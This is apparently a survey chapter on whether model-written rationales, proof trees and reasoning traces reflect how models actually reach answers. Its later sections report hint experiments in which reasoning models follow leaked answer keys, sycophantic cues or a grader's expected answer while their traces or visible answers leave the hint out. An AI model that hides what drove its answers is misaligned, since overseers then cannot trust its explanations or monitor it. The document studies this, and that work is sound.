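A system that outputs both a label and a rationale can produce them in either order, and the order limits what each can depend on. The formulas in the table give the probability of producing a particular rationale and label together, where x is the input, y the label and r the rationale.

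| Order | Probability | Rationale can depend on | Label can depend on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain, then predict from the rationale alone | p(r given x) · p(y given r) | input | rationale |
| Explain, then predict from both | p(r given x) · p(y given x and r) | input | input and rationale |
| Predict, then explain | p(y given x) · p(r given x and y) | input and label | input |

Camburu and colleagues built a predict-then-explain system from three parts. An encoder turned the two sentences into a list of numbers, and a classifier computed the label from that list. A text generator then received the same list together with the label and wrote the rationale. The rationale could not influence the label, because the classifier had finished before the generator started. It could only have an effect during training, when the whole system minimized

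α · (label error) + (1 − α) · (rationale error)

with α set to 0.6, so that learning to write rationales also changed the encoder.

This system labeled 83.96% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 84.01% for the same design without rationales. Camburu and colleagues read 80 of the rationales that accompanied correct labels and judged only 35% to be correct. Yet the system's rationales scored 22.4 on BLEU, which measures how many word sequences a text shares with human-written ones, while human rationales for the same pair scored 22.5 when compared with each other. BLEU is therefore not much use for checking whether a rationale is correct.

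In Camburu and colleagues' explain-then-predict system, a generator wrote a rationale from the two sentences, and a separate network chose the label from the rationale alone. Label accuracy fell to about 82%, but 64% of the rationales from the better of two generators were correct. They concluded that when this system gets a label right, there is more reason to trust that it does so for the right reasons. Writing the rationale first may not explain all of the improvement in rationales, though. They had tuned the first system for label accuracy rather than for its rationales, and the better generator had an attention mechanism. The generator without one got 50% of its rationales right.

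A rationale's wording can also reveal the label. When Camburu and colleagues trained a network to guess the label from a human-written rationale alone, it was right 97% of the time. A phrase like "does not imply" suggests "neutral" whatever the sentences are about. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) notes that the generator must therefore predict a label implicitly before it can write a suitable rationale. The rationale then determines the label the system prints, but nothing explains the earlier, implicit prediction. This problem is much like the code between selector and predictor in systems that highlight words before predicting.

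Predicting from the rationale alone also works badly when the rationale was meant to be read alongside the question. For example, "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time" is harder to use without the question. Wiegreffe and colleagues gave networks human-written rationales with and without the original input. On e-SNLI, where workers had to write self-contained sentences, adding the input raised accuracy only from 97.7% to 98.7%. On CoS-E version 1.11, it raised accuracy from 68.6% to 80.8%. When a model rather than a person wrote the CoS-E rationales, accuracy without the question was 45.5%.

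Rajani and colleagues avoided this problem by giving their classifier the question as well as the generated rationale. On the development set of CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose from 63.8% without rationales to 72.6% with them. The rationales probably corrected some answers, but the classifier could also answer without using them, so the accuracy doesn't show which answers they changed.

Narang and colleagues simplified rationale generation by training a single model to write the label and the rationale as one piece of text. They used T5, a Google language model, and put "explain" in front of the input when they wanted a rationale. For a movie review that complained about the acting, the target output was "negative explanation: the acting was terrible". The model learned from labeled examples with and without rationales, and as few as 100 rationales were enough to get a better BLEU score on e-SNLI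 than any previous system.

Order still matters when the model writes the label and rationale in a single output. The model computes each word from the input and the words already written, and here the label comes first. Ye and Durrett (2022) explain in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* that a later rationale cannot influence the label if the model always takes the most probable next word. But if a program compares several complete outputs and keeps the most probable one, the rationale can affect which label is chosen, because a more probable rationale makes the whole output more probable.

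The largest version of Narang and colleagues' model had 11 billion parameters, which are the values set during training. Raters accepted 90% of its e-SNLI rationales, a rate 12 percentage points higher than for the human-written ones. Its rationales also had a higher BLEU score. Narang and colleagues suspect that the model learned the peculiarities of the dataset, and do not think that it explains better than people do.

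### From thousands of examples to a few

Paying people to write rationales for every new task is expensive. Marasović and colleagues therefore tested how well models could learn from 48 examples per task, using e-SNLI, ECQA and two other datasets. They trained versions of T5 on the examples. They also tested GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter language model, by putting 28 to 45 examples in its prompt, without changing its parameters.

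Annotators then judged whether each rationale justified the answer. "Yes" counted as 100 points, "weak yes" as 67, "weak no" as 33 and "no" as 0. The average was 43 for a model with about 3 billion parameters, 51 for GPT-3 and 76 for the human-written rationales. GPT-3 gave fewer correct answers than the smaller model on three of the four datasets, but its rationales were more plausible on all four. The annotators only saw rationales for correct answers, so GPT-3's wrong answers did not lower its score.

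Within these averages, scores differed widely between labels. GPT-3 scored 66 for neutral pairs in e-SNLI but 27 for entailment, where people scored only 64. In a dataset of social media posts, the models scored more than 90 for inoffensive posts because they had learned to write "This post does not imply anything offensive" every time.

In *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021) compared GPT-3's rationales with the crowd-written ones. They gave GPT-3 the correct label because annotators who disagreed with a label tended to rate its explanation lower. For each of 250 items per dataset, three annotators chose the better of the two rationales or called it a tie. Wiegreffe and colleagues ran the comparison twice, first with crowd-written examples in the prompt and then with examples they had carefully written themselves.

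| Dataset | Examples in the prompt | Preferred the crowd's rationale | Tie | Preferred GPT-3's rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | crowd-written | 20.3% | 34.9% | 44.8% |
| CoS-E | researchers' own | 7.2% | 13.9% | 78.9% |
| ECQA | crowd-written | 52.7% | 12.9% | 34.4% |
| ECQA | researchers' own | 44.5% | 9.7% | 45.7% |
| e-SNLI | crowd-written | 63.6% | 11.6% | 24.8% |
| e-SNLI | researchers' own | 49.6% | 9.7% | 40.7% |

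GPT-3's result for CoS-E is not much of an achievement, because the CoS-E rationales it was compared with were poor. When the prompt contained CoS-E examples, GPT-3 even reproduced the sentence about rivers and valleys. The results for ECQA and e-SNLI are more impressive, since GPT-3 had only 8 to 24 examples in each prompt and its rationales came close to those in datasets that took thousands of hours to write.

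Wiegreffe and colleagues also found that GPT-3's rationales were grammatical and mostly factual but added less new information than those in ECQA and e-SNLI. All three annotators found the rationale acceptable for 46% of the CommonsenseQA questions and 32% of the SNLI pairs. When GPT-3 wrote four more rationales for each item, all three annotators accepted at least one of the five for 80% of the questions and 51% of the pairs. Wiegreffe and colleagues then trained a filter on such judgments to pick the best candidate. The filter selects for plausibility, because the annotators judged how well a rationale supports a label GPT-3 had been given.

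A prompted model can explain before or after it answers, and Ye and Durrett compared the two orders. One test used artificial puzzles. A typical puzzle states, among other facts, that Mary hangs out with Danielle, that Danielle is a student, that James hangs out with Thomas and that Thomas is a plumber. It then asks who hangs out with a student. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 answered 72% of the puzzles correctly without explanations, 87% when it explained first and 81% when it answered first. The rise from 72% to 81% must come from the explanations in the prompt's examples, because the model wrote its own rationales only after answering.

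Explaining before answering sometimes lowered accuracy. InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, got 57% of the e-SNLI pairs right without explanations, 59% when it answered first and 42% when it explained first.

The order also affected the types of errors. When InstructGPT answered the puzzles first, the answer followed from the rationale in 95% of cases, but only 52% of the rationales were true to the puzzle. A model that has already answered "James" can support the answer by writing that Thomas is a student. When InstructGPT explained first, so that the rationale could influence the answer, 73% of the rationales were true to the puzzle, but the answer followed from the rationale in only 65% of cases.

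### Reasoning traces

Chain-of-thought prompting, which Wei and colleagues popularized in 2022, also puts the explanation first, but its purpose is to get better answers. According to Ye and Durrett, the early gains were large on tasks that resemble running a program, such as adding long numbers, but mild on questions about everyday knowledge. This makes sense if the explanation serves as working memory. A model that writes down a carried digit can reread it when computing the next digit, whereas a commonsense question may have no intermediate result worth writing down.

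Also in 2022, Zelikman and colleagues had a model write rationales and answers, then trained it further on the rationales that led to correct answers. People no longer had to write thousands of rationales, but they still had to supply the correct answers.

Reasoning models extend this with reinforcement learning. The model writes several reasoning traces for the same problem, and a program compares each final answer with the correct one. Training then makes the traces that led to correct answers more probable and the others less probable. In this basic form, only the final answer is scored, so a trace with a correct answer gets the full reward even if it contains a wrong step or omits a consideration that affected the answer.

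A model trained on e-SNLI learns to imitate explanations that people wrote for other people. Reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers instead favors whatever reasoning text helps the model get the answer, even if a reader would find it unclear or incomplete. This text comes before the answer and can affect it, unlike a rationale written afterwards. But the model still has access to the question while it generates the answer, so it doesn't have to rely on the reasoning text, and only separate tests can show how much it did.

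### Four texts that a user may see

A user of a reasoning model may see four different texts that all look like explanations. This table shows invented examples for a case where someone asks such a model to label the pair about the woman and the child in the swing.

| Text | When it is written | What it might contain |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reasoning trace | Before the answer | "She could be a babysitter. Pairs like this that mention a mother are usually neutral. So neutral." |
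| Summary of the trace | From the trace, once some or all of it exists | "Considered whether the woman must be the child's mother." |
| Explanation inside the answer | With the answer | "The premise doesn't establish that they are related, so the label is neutral." |
| Justification requested afterwards | After the answer | "A child is not necessarily a daughter, and a woman is not necessarily a mother." |

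Only the raw trace mentions that such pairs are usually neutral. Someone predicting the model's next label would need to know this, because the model might apply the same rule of thumb to a pair where the premise does identify the mother. The other three texts are incomplete but contain nothing false.

A summary of the trace is written in a second step, and it may omit the part that mattered even if the trace accurately reflects how the model reached its answer. A reader who has only the summary can't check for this. A summary used only for display also has no influence on the answer.

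The explanation inside the answer probably came too late to affect the label, because the trace had already reached "neutral" before the model began to write the answer. This is easy to misread because the explanation comes before the word "neutral" in the table, as in explain-then-predict. Without a trace, the same sentence could have influenced the label.

A justification requested after the model has answered cannot have influenced that answer. How accurately it describes the model's reasoning also depends on whether the model still has the reasoning trace in its input. If the software has removed the trace, the model must work out a reason from the question and the answer, much as a crowd worker does when explaining a label that someone else chose.

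### What made the format popular and what it costs

The main advantage of free text is that it can include background knowledge, as the sentence about race tracks does. Background knowledge can also make a short answer more useful. Marasović and colleagues mention the question "Which linguist invented the lightbulb?" The correct answer is "none", which on its own might look as if the model failed to find the name. If the model adds that Thomas Edison invented it and was not a linguist, the user learns that the question was based on a mistake.

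Rationales are also easy to get and to read. Integrated gradients requires access to a model's internals, and LIME has to run the model thousands of times for one explanation. Any model that can write can produce a rationale, including a commercial model that people can reach only over the internet. People can read the rationale without learning what a score of −0.05 means.

The cost, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, is that training on human rationales doesn't tie the text to the computation behind the answer. The model minimizes

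− Σ log p(rₜ given x, y and r₁ … rₜ₋₁)

where rₜ is word number t of the human-written rationale. The formula contains the input, the label and the person's words, but nothing about how the model arrived at the label.

Researchers disagree about how much it helps for the same model to produce both the prediction and the rationale. Marasović and colleagues consider such rationales "arguably more faithful" than post-hoc explanations, because they are part of the model's own output. But Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith argue that a large model could learn to label and to imitate human rationales equally well without using the same information for both, so its rationales need testing before anyone treats them as faithful. Narang and colleagues say their own system "could potentially just make up a reasonable-sounding explanation".

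The skeptics have the better argument, because a shared network allows the two outputs to rest on the same information but doesn't require it. A further check of GPT-3 by Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues also gives reason for caution. They separated the items that GPT-3 would have labeled correctly from those it would have got wrong. Given the correct label, GPT-3 wrote competitive rationales even for the items it would have got wrong. Those rationales supported labels that GPT-3 would not have chosen, so they could not have been accounts of how it decided.

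## Structured explanations built from facts, proofs and programs

A free-text rationale can skip a step without the reader noticing. Structured explanations restrict the form of the text so that gaps are easier to find. Wiegreffe and Marasović point out that these explanations have no common definition. Each dataset has its own rules. Some require only a list of facts, while others require something close to a proof.

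### Chains and graphs of facts

The shortest chain has two facts, as in the 9,980 science questions that Khot, Clark and colleagues (2019) collected in *QASC*. One question asks what the differential (uneven) heating of air can be harnessed for. The facts "Differential heating of air produces wind" and "Wind is used for producing electricity" together lead to the answer, electricity production. The word "wind" connects the two facts but appears in neither the question nor the answer, which makes such facts hard to find with an ordinary search. In 96% of the questions, at least one of the two facts shared fewer than three words with the question and answer combined, not counting very common words.

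For *WorldTree*, Jansen, Wainwright and colleagues (2018) wrote longer explanations, averaging 6.3 sentences, for 1,680 elementary school science questions. Every sentence has to share a word with the question, the answer or another sentence in the explanation, so that the sentences form a graph. For example, an explanation of why liquid water becomes water vapor when its molecules gain kinetic energy includes "Water is a kind of liquid" and a definition of boiling. It also includes "To add means to increase", which is there only to connect sentences that use different words.

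A shared word is only weak evidence that two sentences are related. Jansen and colleagues mention the risk that a program will connect a sentence about Apple computers to a question about whether apples are fruit. The graph also doesn't show which facts combine to give which conclusion.

How many facts an explanation needs depends on the reader. Suppose the question is which feature helps a tree survive a forest fire, and the answer is thick bark. A science teacher only needs to be reminded that bark is a protective covering, but a five-year-old may also need to be told that fire harms trees. Jansen and colleagues wrote their explanations for readers who know even less than the five-year-old, because they wanted to train programs on them.

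### Linking a question to a passage

Lamm, Palomaki and colleagues (2020), in *QED*, designed a structure for questions that a given passage answers. For the question "who wrote the film howl's moving castle?", the explanation has three parts:

1. **Sentence:** the one stating that Hayao Miyazaki wrote and directed *Howl's Moving Castle*, an animated film.
2. **Reference:** "the film howl's moving castle" in the question and "Howl's Moving Castle" in the sentence are the same thing.
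3. **Entailment:** if someone wrote and directed a film, that person wrote it.

The passage also states that Diana Wynne Jones wrote the novel of the same name. If a system answered "Diana Wynne Jones", the second part of its explanation would have to equate the film with the novel, and a reader could find the mistake there.

Lamm and colleagues tested this with 354 people, who judged whether answers were correct when half of them were wrong. People judged 67.5% correctly without an explanation, 69.7% when the relevant sentence was highlighted, and 70.2% when the matching phrases were marked as well. Even with the full explanation, they accepted about half of the wrong answers. The gain is small, even though the researchers made the explanations by hand to imitate a system that reasons this way.

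### An entailment tree and its three checks

An entailment tree shows which facts combine to give which conclusion. *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) introduced EntailmentBank, which has 1,840 trees for grade-school science questions. The average tree has 7.6 statements and 3.2 steps. The paper's model generated the smaller tree below, slightly shortened, for a question about how a sad person could cheer up. The answer is "listen to music".

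- Fact 1: Music is a kind of entertainment.
- Fact 2: Entertainment can be used to cheer up a person.
- Intermediate conclusion, from facts 1 and 2: Music can be used to cheer up a person.
- Fact 3: A sad person may want to cheer up.
- Root, from the intermediate conclusion and fact 3: A sad person may want to cheer up by listening to music.

A reader can check the facts, the steps and the root separately. The failures in the table are invented, except the one about the dark room, which comes from Dalvi and colleagues.

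| Check | Result for the music tree | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Is each fact true? | Yes | "Filling in tax forms is a kind of entertainment." The steps would work as well as before. |
| Does each step follow? | Yes, by a loose standard | One person is in a dark room, and another is looking in from outside. A model concluded from this that the second person can see the first. |
| Does the root state the answer? | Yes | The root is "A sad person may want to cheer up", which is true but does not mention music. |

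The standard for steps is loose because Dalvi and colleagues accept any conclusion that "a person would typically infer". Facts 1 and 2 don't strictly prove the intermediate conclusion, since it might be that only some kinds of entertainment cheer people up and music isn't one of them.

### Programs

The steps of an explanation can also be lines of code. In an invented example, a baker makes 3 trays of 12 rolls and sells 10, and the question is how many are left:

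```
baked = 3 * 12
left = baked - 10
```

A computer can run these lines and get 26, so nobody has to check the arithmetic. But if the first line were `baked = 3 + 12`, the program would still run and give 5. A reader therefore still has to compare each line with the question. Only experiments with users can show whether people do this better with a program or a graph than with prose.

### How models generate trees and researchers score them

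Many tree generators work in a loop. They retrieve facts from a collection, combine some of them into a new statement, add it to the available facts and repeat until they reach the answer. *METGEN* (2022) first discards facts that seem irrelevant. In each round, it tries the most promising steps and keeps only the best partial trees, stopping when it has proved the answer or reached a maximum depth. *Entailment Tree Explanations via Iterative Retrieval-Generation Reasoner* (Ribeiro, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that searches for new facts before each step, and reports a gain of around 300% in overall correctness on EntailmentBank. A gain of 300% quadruples a score, so the earlier score can't have been much above 25%.

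Dalvi and colleagues' own system was an 11-billion-parameter version of T5 that wrote the whole tree in one go. They compared its trees with the annotators' trees on the choice of facts, the structure of the steps and the wording of the intermediate conclusions. The first three scores in the table are F1 out of 100. The last column is the share of trees with no errors on any of the three.

| What the model received | Facts | Steps | Intermediate conclusions | Whole tree correct |
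|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the facts it needed | 99.0 | 51.5 | 71.2 | 35.3% |
| The same facts among irrelevant ones | 89.1 | 41.4 | 66.2 | 25.6% |
| Facts retrieved from the full collection | 39.9 | 7.4 | 35.9 | 2.9% |

Missing facts are a large part of the problem. In the hardest setting, the search found only 66% of the facts the trees needed. Even when a fact is available, the model may leave it out. One tree meant to explain why moving towards carbon dioxide helps mosquitoes find food omitted the fact that mosquitoes eat animal blood, so nothing in it connected animals to food.

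The scores also understate the model's performance, because a question can have several valid trees. If an annotator combines three facts in one step and the model combines them in two, the model scores full marks for facts and zero for steps. When people judged 50 trees from the easiest setting, they accepted 58%, compared with about 35% for the automatic score.

The same problem affects explanation graphs. *On the Challenges of Evaluating Compositional Explanations in Multi-Hop Inference* (Jansen, Smith and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of explaining why clearing trees leads to soil erosion. The reference explanation describes plant roots as an inhibitor of erosion. A model produced a good explanation that included "Tree roots decrease soil erosion", but it shared no facts with the reference, so the automatic evaluation rated it neither relevant nor complete. Science teachers marked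 about 18 additional facts per question as relevant, while the original explanations had only 6 on average. Even with these additions, automatic scores underestimated the completeness of explanations by up to 36% across three models. Two teachers gave a fact the same rating only 61% of the time.

### Tasks that don't fit, and the cost of annotation

Science questions suit this format because people largely agree on the facts and on what follows from them. But about 20% of the questions that Jansen and colleagues considered for *WorldTree* needed spatial, mathematical or other specialized knowledge that their graphs could not easily express. QED's structure fits 77% of the questions with a correct short answer in the passage. It does not fit a question about where a film was shot, for example, because the locations are spread over several sentences.

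Other tasks have no agreed rules of inference. Wiegreffe and Marasović mention detecting deception and predicting whether someone will reoffend, tasks that people may struggle to explain even after intensive training. An annotator could still draw a tree for such a case, but nobody could check whether its steps were valid.

Annotation is also slow. Each WorldTree annotator needed about 60 hours of training, then 10 to 15 minutes per question, including review. An EntailmentBank tree took about 20 minutes, and the whole dataset of 1,840 trees took about 600 paid hours. By comparison, e-SNLI has rationales for 570,000 sentence pairs.

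### A valid proof may not be the model's reason

A valid tree shows that an answer follows from certain facts, but not that the model used those facts to choose it. The EntailmentBank generator receives the answer along with the question and has to build a tree that ends in that answer, so the tree is a post-hoc explanation.

Lamm and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their QED system, where one component chooses the answer and another then looks for the matching phrases. They want future systems to give faithful explanations, but leave open how to measure faithfulness.

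Programs can be more faithful than trees in one respect, because the answer depends on the code if the software gets it by running the program. The code still doesn't explain why the model wrote `3 * 12` rather than `3 + 12`. If the model answers first and writes the program afterwards, the program is no more guaranteed to be faithful than a tree is.

### Correct answers with invalid traces

Reasoning traces are usually written in ordinary language, so a program can't reliably check whether their steps are valid. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (September 2026), avoided this difficulty by using iGSM, a collection of artificial grade-school mathematics problems. The program that generates each problem also records which quantities depend on which others.

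In one iGSM problem, each manatee has 18 ilea (parts of the intestine), each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than a manatee has ilea, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as the marsh has manatees. The question is how many organs the marsh has. iGSM keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23, so a correct trace computes 18 + 3 = 21 manatees, 21 glands per manatee, 21 + 18 = 16 organs per manatee and 21 × 16 = 14 organs in the marsh.

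The checker tests whether each line uses only quantities that the trace has already defined, whether those are the quantities the problem prescribes, and whether the arithmetic is right. The trace must also end with the quantity in the question. Puduppully and colleagues trained a small language model with 124 million parameters from scratch, using only valid traces for problems of up to 15 operations. They tested it on 4,096 problems at each level of difficulty.

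| Operations needed | Correct answers | Share of correct answers with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% |
| 21 | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| 22 | 67.8% | 21.4% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% |

At 23 operations, 750 correct answers had invalid traces. The checker could not parse 352 of these traces. Another 384 were internally consistent and had correct arithmetic but didn't match the problem, usually because a line used the wrong quantity. The answer could still be right if the wrong quantity happened to have the right value, or if a later multiplication by zero removed the error.

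The checker is stricter than a teacher. In the manatee problem, it would reject a line that added the number of manatees, rather than the number of glands, to the number of ilea, even though the problem states that there are as many glands as manatees. It is also too lenient in one way, because it doesn't check whether a line should add or multiply. At 23 operations, it passed 109 traces that came with wrong answers. The 31.6% is therefore the share of correct answers whose traces failed this checker, and a person would accept the reasoning in some of those traces.

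Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on damaged traces. A model trained on traces from unrelated problems never wrote a valid trace, yet it answered 82% of problems within the training range correctly. A model that wrote no trace got 88%, so this result is weak evidence that an invalid trace can be useful. Shuffled traces are better evidence. When about the first 30% of each training trace was a jumble of word fragments, the model solved 75% of the 15-operation problems, compared with 25% for the model without traces. The jumble still contained the names and numbers, and the rest of the trace was intact.

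Puduppully and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't measure faithfulness, and that an invalid trace doesn't show that the model did no useful reasoning internally. They don't think results from small models and artificial problems can be extrapolated directly to the most advanced systems, and they don't dispute that monitoring reasoning traces can be useful. But they warn that traces that are reliable on familiar problems may become unreliable on harder ones, so researchers need to test this directly.

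## Testing whether a rationale reflects how the model decided

Checking the steps of a trace, as Puduppully and colleagues did, can show that the reasoning is invalid, but not whether the model relied on it. Nobody has a list of the model's real reasons to compare a rationale with, so most researchers change something on purpose and look at the effect. If they add one sentence to a question, for example, and the model's answer changes, they know the sentence mattered and can check whether the rationale mentions it.

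### Planting a hint

In a hint test, a model first answers a multiple-choice question. It then gets the same question with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the researcher checks whether its rationale mentions the professor. The score is the share of switches in which the rationale acknowledges the hint.

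Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023, and Chen and colleagues applied it to reasoning models in 2025. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarizes their results. Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. They also found that when reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints more often, the models mentioned doing so in fewer than 2% of cases.

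Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models had between 7 billion and 685 billion parameters, except for one whose size is undisclosed. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the answer that a written hint suggested. Young used two automatic classifiers to check whether the model acknowledged the hint in these cases.

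| Hint | What the model reads | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the two-stage classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | It chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | Tags that contain an answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grader | The grading program expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
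| Unethical | Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The sixth hint moved the wrong answer to the top of the list. It added no text that a rationale could mention, so Young left it out of this comparison.

The classifiers give different results partly because they measure different things. The two-stage classifier searches the trace for phrases such as "professor believes" and counts any match as an acknowledgment. A panel of three language models then classifies only the traces without a match. Claude Sonnet 4 classified every trace by whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Suppose a model writes in its trace that it is ignoring the professor's opinion, then argues for the professor's answer on other grounds. The two-stage classifier would count this as an acknowledgment and Claude Sonnet 4 probably would not, which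 may explain the large difference for sycophancy.

Nobody labeled a sample of the traces by hand, so it's hard to know which classifier is more accurate. Young warns against taking the absolute rates at face value but describes the ranking of the models as stable, which the results don't support very well. Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh of 12 according to Claude Sonnet 4, with 68.3%, and first according to the two-stage classifier, with 98.9%. However, both classifiers rank Seed-1.6-Flash last, at under 40%. The number of parameters a model uses for each word explained only about 7% of the variation between models.

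DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of the hints in this study, compared with 39% in the study by Chen and colleagues. The higher rate is not good evidence that the model improved, because Young's hints were more explicit, the classifier used a broader definition of acknowledgment, and the company serving the model may have updated it between the studies.

All of these hints also pointed to wrong answers, which may affect how often models acknowledge them. Young cites a logic-puzzle experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

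### The trace and the visible answer

The results in the table are for reasoning traces, which many users never see. Young searched the traces and the visible answers separately for keywords such as "professor" and "unauthorized". About 87.5% of the traces contained a keyword, compared with 28.6% of the answers.

A second paper by Young (2026), *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, breaks this gap down for 10,506 cases in which a model gave the hinted wrong answer. The keywords appeared in both the trace and the answer in 32.4% of cases, only in the trace in 55.4%, only in the answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. The trace-only share differed a lot between models. It was 93.0% for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI whose 819 answers never contained a keyword, and 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B.

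Keyword counts are a crude measure. The keyword lists include "source", "pattern", "consistent" and "evaluation", which a trace of several thousand words could easily contain for reasons unrelated to the hint. A rationale can also refer to the hint without using any of the keywords.

*Lie to Me* describes the models as suppressing the acknowledgment in their answers. The later paper instead proposes that training is responsible, since rewarding correct final answers does not encourage a model to mention the hint where users can see it. The visible answer might also omit the hint simply because it is much shorter than the trace and leaves out most of its content. Telling these explanations apart would require measuring how often answers omit other, harmless considerations.

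Whatever the cause, someone who reads only the answers would miss more than half of the cases in this study. The traces are more useful for monitoring, even if they aren't fully faithful, because a person or program looking for signs of trouble only needs the trace to mention the leaked answer key, not to describe accurately how much the key affected the answer.

### Inserting words and checking whether the rationale mentions them

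Hint tests use a few fixed sentences, whereas Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, searched for words that change the prediction when inserted into an ordinary input. In one e-SNLI pair, the premise describes a man in a black suit playing in an orchestra, and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit". The model predicted "neutral", with the rationale that not all men are tall. Adding "blue" before "suit" changed the prediction to "contradiction". That label is reasonable because the suit is black, but the new rationale, "A man is not a tall person", doesn't mention "blue", the word that changed the prediction.

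Atanasova and colleagues tested small T5 models that they had trained on human-written rationales. They inserted words into the inputs, using either random adjectives and adverbs or the suggestions of a second model trained for this purpose. They found an insertion that changed the predicted label for 61% to 67% of the e-SNLI inputs. When the label changed, the rationale omitted the inserted words in 49% to 58% of cases on e-SNLI and 82% to 88% on CoS-E. One of the researchers read 800 rationales to check for paraphrases of the inserted words and found none.

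They also tested whether a model's predictions were consistent with its own rationales. One model labeled a pair "neutral" and wrote, "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." The researchers turned this rationale into a new pair, with "People are talking" as the premise and "They are having a chat" as the hypothesis. The model predicted "entailment", contradicting the rationale. This test only works when the rationale follows a suitable template, which was the case for 39% to 45% of the e-SNLI inputs.

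Camburu and colleagues suggested that models might produce more trustworthy rationales if they explained before predicting. Atanasova and colleagues compared four designs, which differed in whether one model both predicted and explained or two models split those tasks, and in whether the rationale was written for a particular label. No design produced consistently more faithful rationales than the others.

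### Relating mention to influence

A model could pass the insertion test by copying the whole input into its rationale, because it would then mention every influential word. In *The Probabilities Also Matter*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) argue that a useful explanation must also leave out words that had no influence. They therefore measure the correlation between a word's influence and whether the rationale mentions it. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) simplifies this to phi-CCT, the correlation between two yes-or-no variables: whether the insertion changed the answer and whether the rationale mentions the insertion.

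Here is an invented result for 100 insertions:

| | Mentioned | Not mentioned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed the answer | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Did not change the answer | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Total | 32 | 68 | 100 |

The correlation is the difference between the products of the two diagonals, divided by the square root of the product of the four row and column totals:

(12 × 60 − 8 × 20) / √(20 × 80 × 32 × 68) = 560 / 1,866 ≈ 0.30

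The model mentions 60% of the influential insertions and 25% of the others, so a mention is some evidence of influence. But 20 of the 32 insertions it mentions had no effect on the answer, so a reader who took every mentioned insertion as a cause would usually be wrong.

Now suppose a second model mentions 60% of all insertions whether they matter or not. Its counts would be 12, 8, 48 and 32, and its correlation would be zero. The original test can't distinguish the two models, because it uses only the 20 influential insertions and both models omit 8 of them.

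*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) describes another version of the original test, in which the score is 1 minus the share of *all* insertions that changed the answer and went unmentioned. Both models would score 1 − 8/100 = 0.92. If insertions rarely change a model's answers, almost any rationale gets a high score.

The correlation by Siegel and colleagues also takes account of how far the probabilities move. An insertion that raises the probability of a label from 49% to 51% may change the answer, while one that raises it from 1% to 49% may not, although its effect is much larger. Siegel and colleagues measure the effect as

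TVD = ½ Σ |P(label before) − P(label after)|

where TVD stands for total variation distance and the sum runs over all the labels. In one of their examples, the premise describes a carriage pulled by four horses, and the hypothesis is that the horses are scrawny. Inserting "joyous" before "horses" in the premise moved the prediction from neutral to contradiction, with a TVD of 0.7. The new rationale was "The horses are joyous, so they are not scrawny."

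Siegel and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 2 models, released in 2023. When the largest model answered first and then explained, its ECQA rationales omitted 24% of the inserted words that had changed its answer, compared with 29% for e-SNLI. The ECQA rationales were therefore more faithful by the original test, but the correlation was 0.08 for ECQA and 0.41 for e-SNLI. The ECQA rationales were long and repeated much of the question, so they mentioned most insertions regardless of their effect.

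The correlation doesn't account for how a rationale uses a word. The rationale about joyous horses is a bad argument, since joyous horses can be scrawny, but it still counts as a correct mention. The measure also counts a synonym as an omission.

### Cutting or corrupting the reasoning

The tests so far change the question, but when a model writes its reasoning before the answer, researchers can also change the reasoning. Siegel and colleagues distinguish two properties that such experiments might measure. An explanation has explanatory faithfulness if it reflects how the model decided, and causal faithfulness if the answer depends on the text of the explanation. A justification written after the answer can have the first property but not the second.

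Lanham and colleagues tested causal faithfulness in 2023 by cutting traces short, inserting mistakes and paraphrasing the text. Suppose a model solves the problem about the baker by writing "3 × 12 = 36, and 36 − 10 = 26". A researcher changes the first 36 to 38 and has the model continue from there. If it answers 28, it used the number in the trace. If it still answers 26, it may have ignored the trace, or it may have used the text but corrected the mistake. Cutting the trace after the first step avoids this ambiguity, but then the model may work out the second step without writing it down.

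In Young's summary, Lanham and colleagues found that how much the trace influenced the answer varied greatly between tasks. The influence can also vary within a trace. Young cites 2026 work by Ye and colleagues in which the reasoning affected the answer less and less after the first 70% to 85% of the trace.

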